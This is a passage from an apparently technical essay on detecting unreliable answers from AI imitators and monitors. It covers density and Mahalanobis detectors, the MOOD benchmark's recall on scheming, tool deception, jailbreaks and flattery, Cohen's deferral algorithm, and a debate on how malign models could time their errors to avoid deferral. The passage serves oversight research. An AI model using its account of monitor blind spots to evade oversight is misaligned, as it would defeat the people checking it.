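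Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that under mild conditions an invertible change of scale turns any density into a uniform one, where every point scores the same and passes the typicality test. Other changes of scale can give the points almost any ranking. Even after the data is forced into a standard shape, in two or more dimensions a suitable transformation can swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

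They also construct an example in which nearly all pixels are shades of black, spread over a wide range of values, and about one in a thousand is white. The white pixels occupy such a small range that their density equals that of the black ones. A viewer would call the white pixels the outliers, but a density score would flag a few dark grey pixels instead.

An engineer could accidentally choose a representation that hides strange queries, because the archive does not show which model and layer to take activations from. Rescaling the activations or mixing them linearly does not change Mahalanobis distance, but models and layers differ in more complicated ways. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz compared many image models and found that the performance of Mahalanobis detectors depends heavily on the representation and can change substantially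 with the pretraining data and fine-tuning.

The proof does not carry over directly to text, because a sentence has a probability instead of a density, and relabelling sentences leaves their probabilities unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh note that arbitrary choices about how to divide text into units cause a similar problem. Perplexity, for example, depends on the number of tokens. If two systems both give a query a total probability of 1/10,000, its perplexity is 100 under the system that splits it into two tokens and 10 under the system that splits it into four.

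### Comparing two densities

A ratio of two densities avoids the problem of scale because rescaling multiplies both by the same factor. The likelihood ratio described earlier, which no other score can outperform in theory, is such a ratio.

Li and colleagues give a simple case in which normal inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and foreign inputs follow one with mean 2, both with a variance of 1. The density of normal inputs is lower at −2 than at 1.5, so −2 is the more unfamiliar input by a density score. But 1.5 is much more likely to be foreign, because the foreign density is about 2.7 times the normal density at 1.5 and only about 0.0025 times at −2.

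For the biologist's copy, engineers could divide a query's probability under a model trained on her archive by its probability under a general language model. Suppose a query about a rare protein has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ under the archive model and 10⁻³⁴ under the general one, while a tax query of the same length has probabilities of 10⁻²⁵ and 10⁻²⁰. Judged by the archive model's probabilities alone, the tax query would wrongly seem more familiar. The ratio corrects this error because it is 10,000 for the protein query and 1/100,000 for the tax query.

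Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend such ratios as the principled method, not merely a repair for density scores. But the second density is a guess about what foreign queries will look like. Le Lan and Dinh see an advantage in having to state this guess openly, since using a plain density score amounts to assuming that foreign inputs are spread evenly over whatever scale the engineers chose. A general language model is a sensible guess for queries that people write about other subjects, but it may be a poor one for the oddly phrased questions that copies of the biologist write for one another.

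### Do these detectors answer the right question?

In a position paper at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, Li and colleagues extended the criticism of density to distance and uncertainty scores. They argued that these scores do not measure whether an input came from a different distribution, as the demonstration with cats and dogs showed, and that no small adjustment will fix this.

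Distance scores can fail for two reasons. First, the model's features may lack the information needed to tell foreign inputs from familiar ones. Researchers tested this by training a simple linear classifier to separate the two using those features. The classifier was given examples of both, which a real detector would not have, and it still made errors on difficult collections. Second, the information may be present but obscured by irrelevant features. When the researchers kept only the most useful directions in feature space, again chosen with the help of foreign examples, the Mahalanobis score improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one foreign collection made the score worse on others, so engineers cannot choose them in advance.

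In the two-dimensional example, dividing by the variance makes differences in the second direction count for little, so Mahalanobis distance can miss foreign queries that differ from the archive mainly in that direction. Li and colleagues found signs of this problem in image features. As they gradually replaced the fitted covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike, the Gaussian described the familiar images less well but detected foreign ones better.

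Detectors based on uncertainty scores did badly on text. Li and colleagues tested them with a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, with 96% accuracy on familiar examples. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of the familiar examples. The detectors also accepted 95% to 96% of sentence pairs drawn from image captions, no better than accepting 95% of pairs at random, and 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia. Accepting the caption pairs may do little harm, because the task is the same and the model may well judge many of them correctly.

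The usual improvements also have limits. Training a model to be unsure about a set of foreign images helped it detect most foreign collections, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding an "other" category worked only for things that resembled the training examples of "other". A model that learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice. Increasing model size brought slow improvement, and even the largest model tested left an error of over 5% that no detector using its features could remove. A model's uncertainty about its own parameters shrinks as familiar data accumulate, whether or not foreign inputs still exist, so estimating that uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either.

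A narrow archive may make unfamiliar queries harder to recognise. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that training a model on data from a single domain compresses its features into the few directions that separate the classes and suppresses those that would reveal a change of domain. The biologist's archive is also a single-domain collection, though a copy that starts from a general language model may keep more of the useful features.

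Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, replies that some poor results come from faulty tests. In a test on scanned documents, a detector ranked a random foreign document as stranger than a random familiar one only 33% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The supposedly foreign documents were memos, but both the model's training data and the data used to fit the detector included memos, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the figure rose to 91%, and a plain Mahalanobis score reached 94%.

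This error is probably not widespread. Balachandran devised a test for it, which flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of familiar and foreign image collections, and that pair is hard for other reasons. The corrected experiments also support much of the position paper's argument. Across 19 clean settings, a linear classifier that had seen foreign examples ranked them correctly 87% to 100% of the time, while no detector fitted only to familiar data matched it. The model therefore contained the information needed to recognise foreign examples, but the detectors could not locate it from familiar data alone.

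Still, a score of 94% on a class the model had never seen is useful. Mahalanobis distance can work well when unfamiliar inputs happen to differ from familiar ones in directions that the model represents and the formula doesn't discount. Engineers who have examples of the queries they fear, such as machine-written subquestions, can train a detector on them. It will probably catch similar queries, but there is less reason to trust it on others.

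### A test on language-model monitors

MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) is a benchmark that Feng and colleagues published in May 2026 to test these scores on modern language models. It tests safety monitors, not human imitators. A monitor reads a conversation between a user and an AI assistant and must flag any bad behaviour by the assistant. The benchmark measures whether detectors of unfamiliar text help a monitor catch kinds of bad behaviour that its training did not cover.

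Commercial monitors learn from such large collections of safety data that it is hard to find a failure they have not seen. Feng and colleagues therefore built a restricted training set, trained their own monitors on it, and tested them on seven types of failure from outside it. To check that the failures were new, they had a language model judge whether conversations matched a description of each type. At least 93% of the conversations in each test set matched, compared with at most 8% of the training conversations, and most of those training matches were mistakes by the judge.

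The basic monitor is a safety classifier, a language model trained to label conversations as safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues also tested an ensemble of five classifiers, which uses the highest of their five scores. For perplexity, they trained a language model to predict whole safe conversations. For Mahalanobis distance, they fitted a Gaussian to the classifier's final-layer activations on safe conversations. They then combined the scores as

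combined score = classifier score + λ × unfamiliarity score,

and chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar types of unsafe conversation. They did not use the new failures to tune λ. The table gives recall, at the 1% false positive rate described earlier, for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters.

| Type of failure | Classifier alone | Ensemble of five | Classifier + perplexity | Classifier + Mahalanobis | Classifier + both |
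|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (the user disguises a harmful request) | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Tool deception: missing tools (the assistant fakes or misuses a software tool) | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Tool deception: hidden calls (the assistant secretly uses a tool) | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
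| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming (the assistant's reasoning reveals a hidden harmful aim) | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling (the assistant steers the user towards self-damaging behaviour) | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding both unfamiliarity scores raises average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. These averages include the familiar failures in the first row. Over the seven new types alone, recall rises from about 31% to 39%, so the best combination still misses most failures of these types. The ensemble does slightly worse than a single classifier because its members' scores are highly correlated.

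No method scored above 14.7% on insecure code or either kind of tool deception. That score was for hidden tool calls and came from a model asked to rate how well each conversation followed a set of written principles. The model averaged only 18.2% overall.

Perplexity does badly on tool deception because it averages over the whole conversation. In one example, a user asks the assistant to order a pizza, and the assistant calls a function that calculates mortgage payments, but very few of the tokens are surprising. Suppose 495 of a conversation's 500 tokens have a surprise (negative log-probability) of 1 nat and the other five have a surprise of 8. The average is 1.07 nats, so the perplexity is 2.9, compared with 2.7 if every token had a surprise of 1 nat. Flattery, by contrast, spreads through a whole reply. If half the tokens had a surprise of 2 nats and the rest 1 nat, the perplexity would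 be 4.5, although no single token was very surprising. A short, decisive oddity in a long query to the biologist's copy, such as the word "worse" where colleagues usually write "better", would likewise barely change the perplexity.

Averaging the activations over all tokens also weakened the Mahalanobis score, giving an average recall of 39.3%, compared with 44.8% when using only the last token. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because the classifier learns to decide from the last token, and because only the last token in this kind of model can draw on all the others.

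They also plotted the activations of a larger monitor to see why the Mahalanobis score helped more with some failures than others. Familiar conversations fell mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Flattering and controlling conversations fell along the same line, so the distance score added little. Conversations with tool deception or insecure code lay further from the line, and the score improved their results the most relative to the classifier alone, though from a starting point near zero. Feng and colleagues explain that a model's activations can lose distinctions that did not matter in training, which agrees with what Li and colleagues found for images.

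The Mahalanobis score raises many false alarms. Combined with the classifier, it flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili, which the training data did not cover. The classifier combined with perplexity flagged 10.9%, and the classifier alone flagged none. Adding only 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian reduced the 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%.

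Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can easily remove false alarms once they have checked that a new kind of conversation is harmless. That is encouraging for an institute whose colleagues start writing to the biologist's copy in a new language, but someone first has to notice the false alarms and collect the examples, then repeat this for each harmless novelty. Teaching the detector to accept Swahili might also lead it to accept bad conversations in Swahili. The recall figures don't measure this, because the seven sets of failures did not include a Swahili version.

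Larger models generally did better, but adding the unfamiliarity scores could help as much as a large increase in size. In the Qwen2.5 family of open models, a monitor with 1.5 billion parameters that used both scores reached 36.7% average recall, slightly more than a classifier with 32 billion parameters (36.0%). The trend was less regular for Gemma, where the combined monitor's average recall fell from 45.7% at 9 billion parameters to 40.8% at 27 billion, possibly because the training settings did not suit the larger model.

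Training on more varied data was not a reliable substitute. Feng and colleagues trained a classifier on six of the seven new failure types and tested it on the seventh. They compared it with six classifiers, each trained on one of those types, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. For Gemma 2 9B, training on all six types together raised recall on scheming from 58% to 82%, but lowered it on jailbreaks from 69% to 61%. The difference was small on most types.

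These results apply only partly to human imitators. The general mechanisms, including the dilution of perplexity and the false alarms on harmless novelties, should apply to any language model. The recall figures do not transfer, because they measure how many harmful conversations MOOD's monitors catch, while a detector for the biologist's copy has to catch answers that differ from hers. MOOD's monitors also read the assistant's replies, which contain much of the evidence. For example, a request for help with a car-maintenance app is ordinary, and the danger appears only when the assistant returns code that an attacker could exploit, so a detector that read only the query would have very little evidence of it.

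## Does disagreement among imitators reveal unreliable answers?

A detector can also compare several imitators. Engineers train multiple models on the biologist's archive, put each new query to all of them, and defer when their answers differ. Models that fit the archive should answer roughly alike if it settles what she would say, but if it doesn't, two models can fit it equally well and still differ on a new query. In the earlier example of the laboratory with the outdated method, one model might learn that she distrusts the laboratory and another that she distrusts the method, so they would disagree about the laboratory's first result from a modern method.

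Measuring disagreement also avoids the false alarms that uncertainty scores produce when the biologist herself would be about equally likely to give either of two answers. Good imitators then agree, because they all give each answer a probability of about 50%. If one model gives 90% to the first answer and another gives 90% to the second, at least one of them is wrong about how likely she is to give each answer.

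### A rule for deferring

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen and colleagues, develops an idealized version of this idea. The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. The list can be infinite and could include every program that runs in linear time. For each query, the imitator follows four steps.

1. It updates the weights. It multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the demonstrator's latest answer, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Only her own answers count, because the imitator's answers contain no new information about her.
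2. It selects a top set of models. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, and α is 0.05. The third model stays because 0.09 is about 9% of 0.99, and the fourth goes because 0.01 is only 1% of the total.
3. It gives each possible answer the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it.
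4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. The imitator defers to the demonstrator with the probability left over.

The table works through the last two steps for two queries, with two models in the top set.

| Query | | "Repeat it" | "Publish it" | "Drop it" | Deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
| | Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | |
| | Imitator | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 20% |
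| Second | Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| | Model 2 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | |
| | Imitator | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 85% |

With two models in the top set, the probability of deferral equals the total variation distance between them. Adding another model can raise this probability but cannot lower it.

If the top set contains the true model of the biologist, the imitator never gives an answer of its own with a higher probability than she would. Other models in the set can block an answer and force a deferral, but they can't make the imitator say something she would never say. An ordinary Bayesian imitator instead averages its models, giving some probability to the program described earlier that matches the biologist until some event E and then behaves quite differently. The cautious imitator either excludes that program from the top set, so that it has no influence, or includes it and defers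 when E occurs.

Cohen and colleagues later used this property to restrain a reinforcement learning agent. Engineers often penalise such an agent for straying from an imitator's behaviour. With an ordinary Bayesian imitator, the penalty amounts to the rule "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do", whereas the cautious imitator changes the rule to "Don't do anything I might never do". For a small enough α, the cautious imitator's penalty is at least as strict as one based on the demonstrator's true behaviour.

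### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantees assume realizability, which means that the true model of the demonstrator is somewhere on the list. Let w be its prior weight. Theorem 2 states that the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least

1 − α/w.

If w is 0.01 and α is 0.001, this probability is at least 90%. The inverse of the true model's weight starts at 100 and never rises on average as the demonstrator's answers come in. It therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1,000, and the true model's weight stays above α as long as its inverse stays below 1,000.

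Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher, gave an example of what happens when α is too large. Suppose the list has 10 billion models with equal weight, and all but the true one would cause harm at the same moment. With α = 1/10,000, the top set holds only 10,000 models, so it probably excludes the true one, in which case nothing prevents the harm. If α were below one in 10 billion, the top set would hold every model, and the true one's disagreement would force a deferral. Setting α therefore requires an estimate of w, and Cohen and colleagues have no general method for estimating it.

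Theorem 1 limits how often the imitator defers. Let θₜ be the probability of deferral on query t and |A| the number of possible answers. Then the expected value of the sum of θₜ³ over all queries is at most

s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

This limit allows infinitely many deferrals, as long as they become rarer. For example, if θₜ were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would still defer about 200 times in the first 10,000 queries and would never stop deferring. The limit is also very loose. With two possible answers and the values of α and w above, s is about 4.8 trillion. Since α must be smaller than w, the limit grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴ as w shrinks.

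Cohen and colleagues also simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each request, the agent decides whether the restaurant should have vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local dishes and a photogenic setting. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 possible models of the agent. A client quits on seeing strong evidence that the recommendations follow the wrong probabilities. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator deferred an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. About three-eighths of the steps contained a request, so the imitator deferred on roughly 4% of requests.

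Assuming equal prior weights, the limit from Theorem 1 for this simulation is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so actual performance can be far better than the guarantee. But the simulation was an easy case, because the true model was on the list, no model was malign, and the choices never became strange.

The caution was still considerable after 1,000 steps. The best-fitting model gave one combination of features a probability of 0.22, but the imitator used 0.11 because a rival model with about one four-millionth of the weight was still in the top set and gave that lower figure.

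### How weak the worst-case bound is

Theorem 5 concerns safety over a whole series of t queries. Let p be the probability of some bad event if the demonstrator answered every query herself. The probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the top set is at most

t²s / ( ln[t²s / 27p] − 3 ln ln[1 + (t²s)^(1/3) / (3p^(1/3))] )³.

This bound approaches zero as p does, so events the demonstrator makes sufficiently unlikely are also unlikely under the imitator. But the bound shrinks only about as fast as 1/(ln 1/p)³. In the example with two answers, α = 0.001 and w = 0.01, it is below 1 for a single query only if p is below about 10⁻⁷³³⁸, and for 1,000 queries only if p is below about 10⁻⁷³⁴⁰⁰⁰. Nobody could establish that a person's chance of causing a disaster is anywhere near that small. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for an imitator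 of a biologist who would cause a disaster once in a billion queries.

The imitator is much safer than this on a single query. If the true model is in the top set, the probability that the imitator itself gives a disastrous answer is at most p, the biologist's own probability of giving one. The imitator defers to her with probability θ, and she then gives a disastrous answer with probability p. The total probability is at most p × (1 + θ), which is never more than 2p. If p is one in a billion and the imitator defers 20% of the time, the total is at most 1.2 in a billion.

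This simple argument also weakens over a long series of queries, because the factor of two can compound with each one. Over 1,000 queries, it allows an increase by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. A useful guarantee for a large tree of copies would have to keep the total increase small. Michael Cohen had not proved that the algorithm could do this, but he thought it probably could, and he was 75% confident that the weakness lay in the proof technique.

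### How many deferrals could malign models force?

Michael Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) presented the algorithm as a theoretical defence against malign models. A malign model contains a planner with its own aims, which predicts the demonstrator accurately until a false prediction would serve those aims. In the discussion of the post, Paul Christiano and others accepted that deferral could stop such models but questioned how many deferrals it would take.

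A small version of Christiano's hard case has five models, one correct and four malign, and five dangerous decisions. On each decision, four models give the same answer and one gives a different answer. On four of the decisions, the model that differs is malign and the disagreement is a false alarm. On the other, the correct model differs because the four malign models all give the same catastrophic answer. The imitator can't tell which decision is which, so it has to defer on all five. With N models of equal weight w, it has to defer about N = 1/w times. Christiano guessed that w for a model of a human is below 2^(−10¹⁴), which would give 1/w at least about 30 trillion digits.

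Cohen replied that, at least at first, many real models would be wrong at once rather than one at a time. Most models of the biologist would fail to predict even her first paragraph. If each of her answers rules out half of the remaining weight, 20 answers multiply the true model's weight relative to its rivals by about a million. The archive would provide many such answers before the imitator received any queries. The slow, one-at-a-time stage would start only when the remaining models could all predict her well and were choosing when to err.

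Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, proposed a rule that separates the two stages. It applies when there are two possible answers and each model predicts one of them with certainty. Suppose the true model has a prior weight of at least δ, and all malign models together have a weight of at most ε. The imitator discards every model with a weight below δ. It then gives an answer only if the models predicting it outweigh the others by more than ε, or if no remaining model disagrees. Otherwise it defers. When one answer leads by more than ε, the benign models alone would have chosen it too, because the malign models don't have enough weight to change the result. Kosoy assumed that such an answer is safe.

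While the surviving models weigh much more than ε in total, the imitator defers only when they are almost evenly split, so each deferral removes about half of their weight. This can happen about log₂(1/ε) times. After that, the survivors weigh roughly ε, and each deferral removes at least one model that weighs δ or more. This can happen about ε/δ times, which gives a total of roughly

log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

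If ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.00001, the imitator defers about 110 times, compared with up to 100,000 if the total depended on 1/δ. Christiano agreed that this settled the question for demonstrators who always give the same answer to the same query. For people who answer with some randomness, he expected deferrals to grow as (ε/δ)², because a malign model could shift the probabilities slightly instead of making one clear error.

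The remaining disagreement was about the size of ε/δ. Christiano thought it could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If the models are a trillion bits long, a malign model just 100 bits shorter than the true one, a difference of one ten-billionth, gets 2¹⁰⁰ times the true model's weight. Padding that malign model with meaningless bits would also produce a huge number of malign models still shorter than the true one, so the imitator could not get rid of them with a few deferrals.

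Cohen's best guess was that the true model is shorter than a malign one. A malign model has to predict what the biologist would say and also determine when to lie, so removing the second part should leave a shorter program. Christiano objected that part of a program, written out separately, can be longer than the whole. For example, a short program can generate a much longer one and then run it. Christiano added that if Cohen were right, one could use the shortest model that fits instead of the algorithm. Cohen accepted this and explained that the algorithm was a precaution in case the guess was wrong.

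They also disagreed about whether malign models would make their errors at different times. Cohen argued that some moments are much better for doing harm than others, so many models would choose the same ones, and a single deferral would expose them all. Spreading out would help malign models as a group by using up the demonstrator's time, but in Cohen's view no single model would gain by going first and being caught. Christiano replied that a competent model would avoid a moment when so many others were likely to trigger a deferral. If there are a billion malign models and the demonstrator will answer only a billion deferrals, at least some should find a moment with no deferral that is still worth exploiting.

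Nobody has measured ε or δ, and the argument about program length does not obviously apply to neural networks, which training produces by making small adjustments to one model. Kosoy's rule is therefore useful mainly for showing what the number of deferrals depends on. It does not establish whether that number is a hundred or more than anyone could answer.

### When no model on the list is right

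Realizability may be an even bigger obstacle. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is infeasible in many contexts, because a computational model of a person will always differ from the person somewhere. If every model in the top set mispredicts the biologist in the same way, their predictions match, so the imitator does not defer.

Cohen argued that imitation at least avoids the usual theoretical difficulty, which is that a computer modeling the whole world would have to contain a model of itself. But a computer modeling one person can be larger than that person. Abram Demski replied in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) that this doesn't make an exact model realistic. Even if only 100 neurons mattered and each had just ten relevant settings, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible configurations.

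A good but imperfect model could also drop out of the top set after an unlucky run of queries. Suppose a benign model accurately predicts how the biologist treats small samples, and a malign one accurately predicts how she treats blurred images. If colleagues send a long run of queries about images, the benign model makes many mistakes and may drop out, after which the malign models can agree on a harmful answer. Cohen's response to a similar example was that each malign model should have a benign counterpart that encodes the same knowledge, so luck would not favour either kind. This is plausible for a search through every reasonable model. A practical search might never find the benign counterpart, and Cohen did not claim to know how to ensure that it would.

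Demski also doubted that engineers could finish the learning in a safe setting and then let the imitator work alone, because two programs can agree for an extraordinarily long time before they differ. For programs up to a given length, the best guaranteed bound on how long learning takes grows faster than any computable function of that length. The biologist might therefore have to remain available indefinitely. Demski's most serious objection was that a malign model can control when a deferral happens, which matters if deferral is not itself safe.

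### From ideal learners to trained networks

The algorithm compares every model on its list, but engineers normally train only one neural network. The obvious substitute is to train the network several times from different random starting points and treat the resulting ensemble as the top set. Training and running a hundred networks takes about a hundred times as much compute as training and running one.

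Whether a hundred is enough depends on how independent the training runs are. If each run had a 10% chance of producing a faithful copy, independently of the others, 29 runs would give a 95% chance of at least one. That copy could block any answer the biologist would never give. But if the runs succeed or fail together, the chance stays close to 10% however many there are. Demski expected the runs to be almost entirely correlated. Kosoy had suggested getting a top set by training from random starting points, and Evan Hubinger raised a similar objection. He cited evidence that networks from the same training process behave alike, and probably become more alike as they get larger. Cohen agreed that ensembles may share errors, and claimed to have solved the problem only for an ideal Bayesian learner.

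In the old story about the tanks, an ideal learner would keep both the brightness rule and the tank rule, and would defer on a Soviet tank under cloud because the two rules disagree there. Brightness is much easier for a network to learn, so ten networks would probably all learn it and agree on the wrong answer.

Ensembles had already worked in robotics, in simpler conditions. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) trained an ensemble of networks, the "novice", to imitate an expert while the two took turns controlling a simulated machine. They compared two rules for when the novice may act. The doubt rule lets it act if the variance among the networks' proposed actions is below a threshold χ. The discrepancy rule lets it act if the average proposed action is within a threshold τ of the expert's action. EnsembleDAgger requires both. Only the doubt rule can save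 the expert work, because the discrepancy rule can't be checked without the expert's action.

In a pendulum-balancing task, the novice was an ensemble of ten networks, and Menda and colleagues adjusted the thresholds so that both rules let it act in the same share of states. The doubt rule let it act mostly in states close to its training data. The discrepancy rule also let it act in scattered states where it agreed with the expert by chance, and these were often dangerous. On a simulated running robot, with five networks, the doubt rule produced better novices for the same loss of performance during training. Disagreement among the networks was thus a better guide to safety than the novice's actual error in the current state.

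That surprising result depends on Menda and colleagues' assumption that the expert stays well away from danger, so that unfamiliar states are riskier. They note that the assumption fails when the expert has to pass close to danger to reach a goal. The expert was another program, a formula in the first task and a trained controller in the second, and each state was a short list of numbers. Under those conditions, networks that fit the same points tend to disagree more on inputs farther from those points. Distance is a less reliable guide for queries in ordinary language, as the question about the worse structure showed.

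### Errors that language models share

Language models tend to disagree more on questions they get wrong. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) adds noise to a model's internal reasoning to produce several lines of thought, then compares their answers. The final answer was wrong about 40% to 70% of the time when few of them agreed, and generally less than 15% of the time when all of them did. The pattern held for five models on three sets of questions.

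A second model can also check the first without answering the question itself. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the words of the first model's answer are according to the second model. This can catch an error that the first model makes with complete confidence, and it needs no examples with known answers. It will miss mistakes that both models would make, because the second model must rate a wrong answer as improbable for the method to work.

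Such shared mistakes are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Two models with no publicly known connection, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong.

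Comparing the overlap in errors with random choices makes it look somewhat more alarming than it is, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The test format can also contribute to the overlap. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the strongest pattern across 24 models, apart from differences in overall skill, came from preferences for particular answer letters. But that pattern depended on one small model and is unlikely to explain why accurate models share the most errors.

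Shared errors also appear in tasks without answer letters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. With that correlation, averaging three equally accurate models reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent. The study cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

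A detector that relies on disagreement among imitators will miss exactly the errors on which all models agree, so the most relevant figure is how often such errors occur. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers to each of many medical questions. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) had three models grade about 1,000 short written answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used four models from different families on science and mathematics problems, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The table gives the share of all questions on which the answers were unanimous and wrong, calculated from these papers' results.

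| Questions | Answers compared | Unanimous and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, three standard tests | 8 candidates | 8%, 10% and 12% |
| Medicine, expert level | 8 candidates | 23% |
| Grading short answers | 3 models | about 9% |
| Graduate-level science | 4 models from different families | 3% |
| Mathematics | 4 models from different families | 0% |
| Colombian law | 15 models | at most 1.6% |

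The rows differ in question difficulty as well as in the models, so they can't establish how much a varied panel helps. They do suggest that agreement is the weakest evidence of a correct answer on the hardest questions. On the expert-level medical questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

In the grading results, each of the three models made between 154 and 169 errors. A detector that deferred to a person whenever the three disagreed would have flagged 155 cases and left 89 errors among the remaining 845 or so. The error rate on unflagged cases would have been about 10.5%, compared with about 16% for a single model. More than half of each model's errors would have gone unflagged because the other two models made the same errors.

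The legal results illustrate why the rule for combining answers matters. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote ignores a correct model that is outvoted, whereas the minimum rule of Cohen and colleagues would let it veto the wrong answer. However, the minimum rule would also let a weak model veto a correct answer, and 15 models will often disagree about questions that the best one answers correctly.

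*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) explains mathematically when agreement is misleading. If a model's errors spread evenly over two wrong answers, neither can attract more than half of its responses, so any answer with more than half must be right. If they spread evenly over three, any answer with more than a third must be right. But if every error leads to the same wrong answer, no level of agreement shows that an answer is right. In the cases where the most common answer was wrong, the errors typically spread over the equivalent of only 1.3 to 1.5 answers. An answer would then need between 67% and 75% of the responses before agreement showed it was right, and even more in about half of those cases.

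The unanimous errors often come from a shared convention. In one chemistry problem from *LLMs as a Jury*, all four models gave the energy released per mole, as chemists usually do, when the expected answer was per gram. Imitators of one person are especially prone to this kind of error. If the biologist has an unusual habit that her archive rarely reveals, models first trained on general human writing will probably all replace it with the usual practice. They will then agree on an answer that may be correct but isn't the one she would give. The experiments above compare models with correct answers, not with a particular person, so they don't measure this.

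An ensemble of the biologist's copies would normally share a base model, an archive and a training method, which is even more than these panels have in common. The five safety classifiers in the MOOD benchmark were of this kind, and did slightly worse together than one alone. Using base models from different families should help, and *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) reports that mixing three families made errors more diverse. But mixing families can't remove errors that come from the archive or from the writing that all the families learned from.

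Engineers could instead try to provoke disagreement. *Unanimously Wrong* showed models their unanimous medical answers along with retrieved evidence against them. Between 14% and 27% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3% to 6% of the correct ones. Telling the models to play devil's advocate without new evidence changed none of 746 answers, so the changes depended on the evidence. Kosoy suggested testing each answer more directly by training a second model to fit the archive equally well but give the opposite answer. If that is almost as easy as training the first, the answer cannot be determined from the archive alone. This method could find a second explanation that ten similar training runs would miss, but it requires a new training run for every answer checked.

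## Can internal activations reveal an unusually produced answer?

If ten copies of the biologist all give the same wrong answer, comparing them won't reveal the error. Engineers could instead examine the activations that a single copy uses to compute its answer. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) flags an output when the model produced it differently from outputs that engineers already trust. It can do so even when the query and answer look normal, because it checks only how the model got from the query to the answer.

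Paul Christiano proposed this in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center, which works mainly on the theory of AI alignment. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally.

### The diamond and the cameras

Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault, watched by several cameras. A model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owners want to know whether the diamond will stay in the vault, but the model predicts only images. The predicted images may look the same even if a thief swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the cameras.

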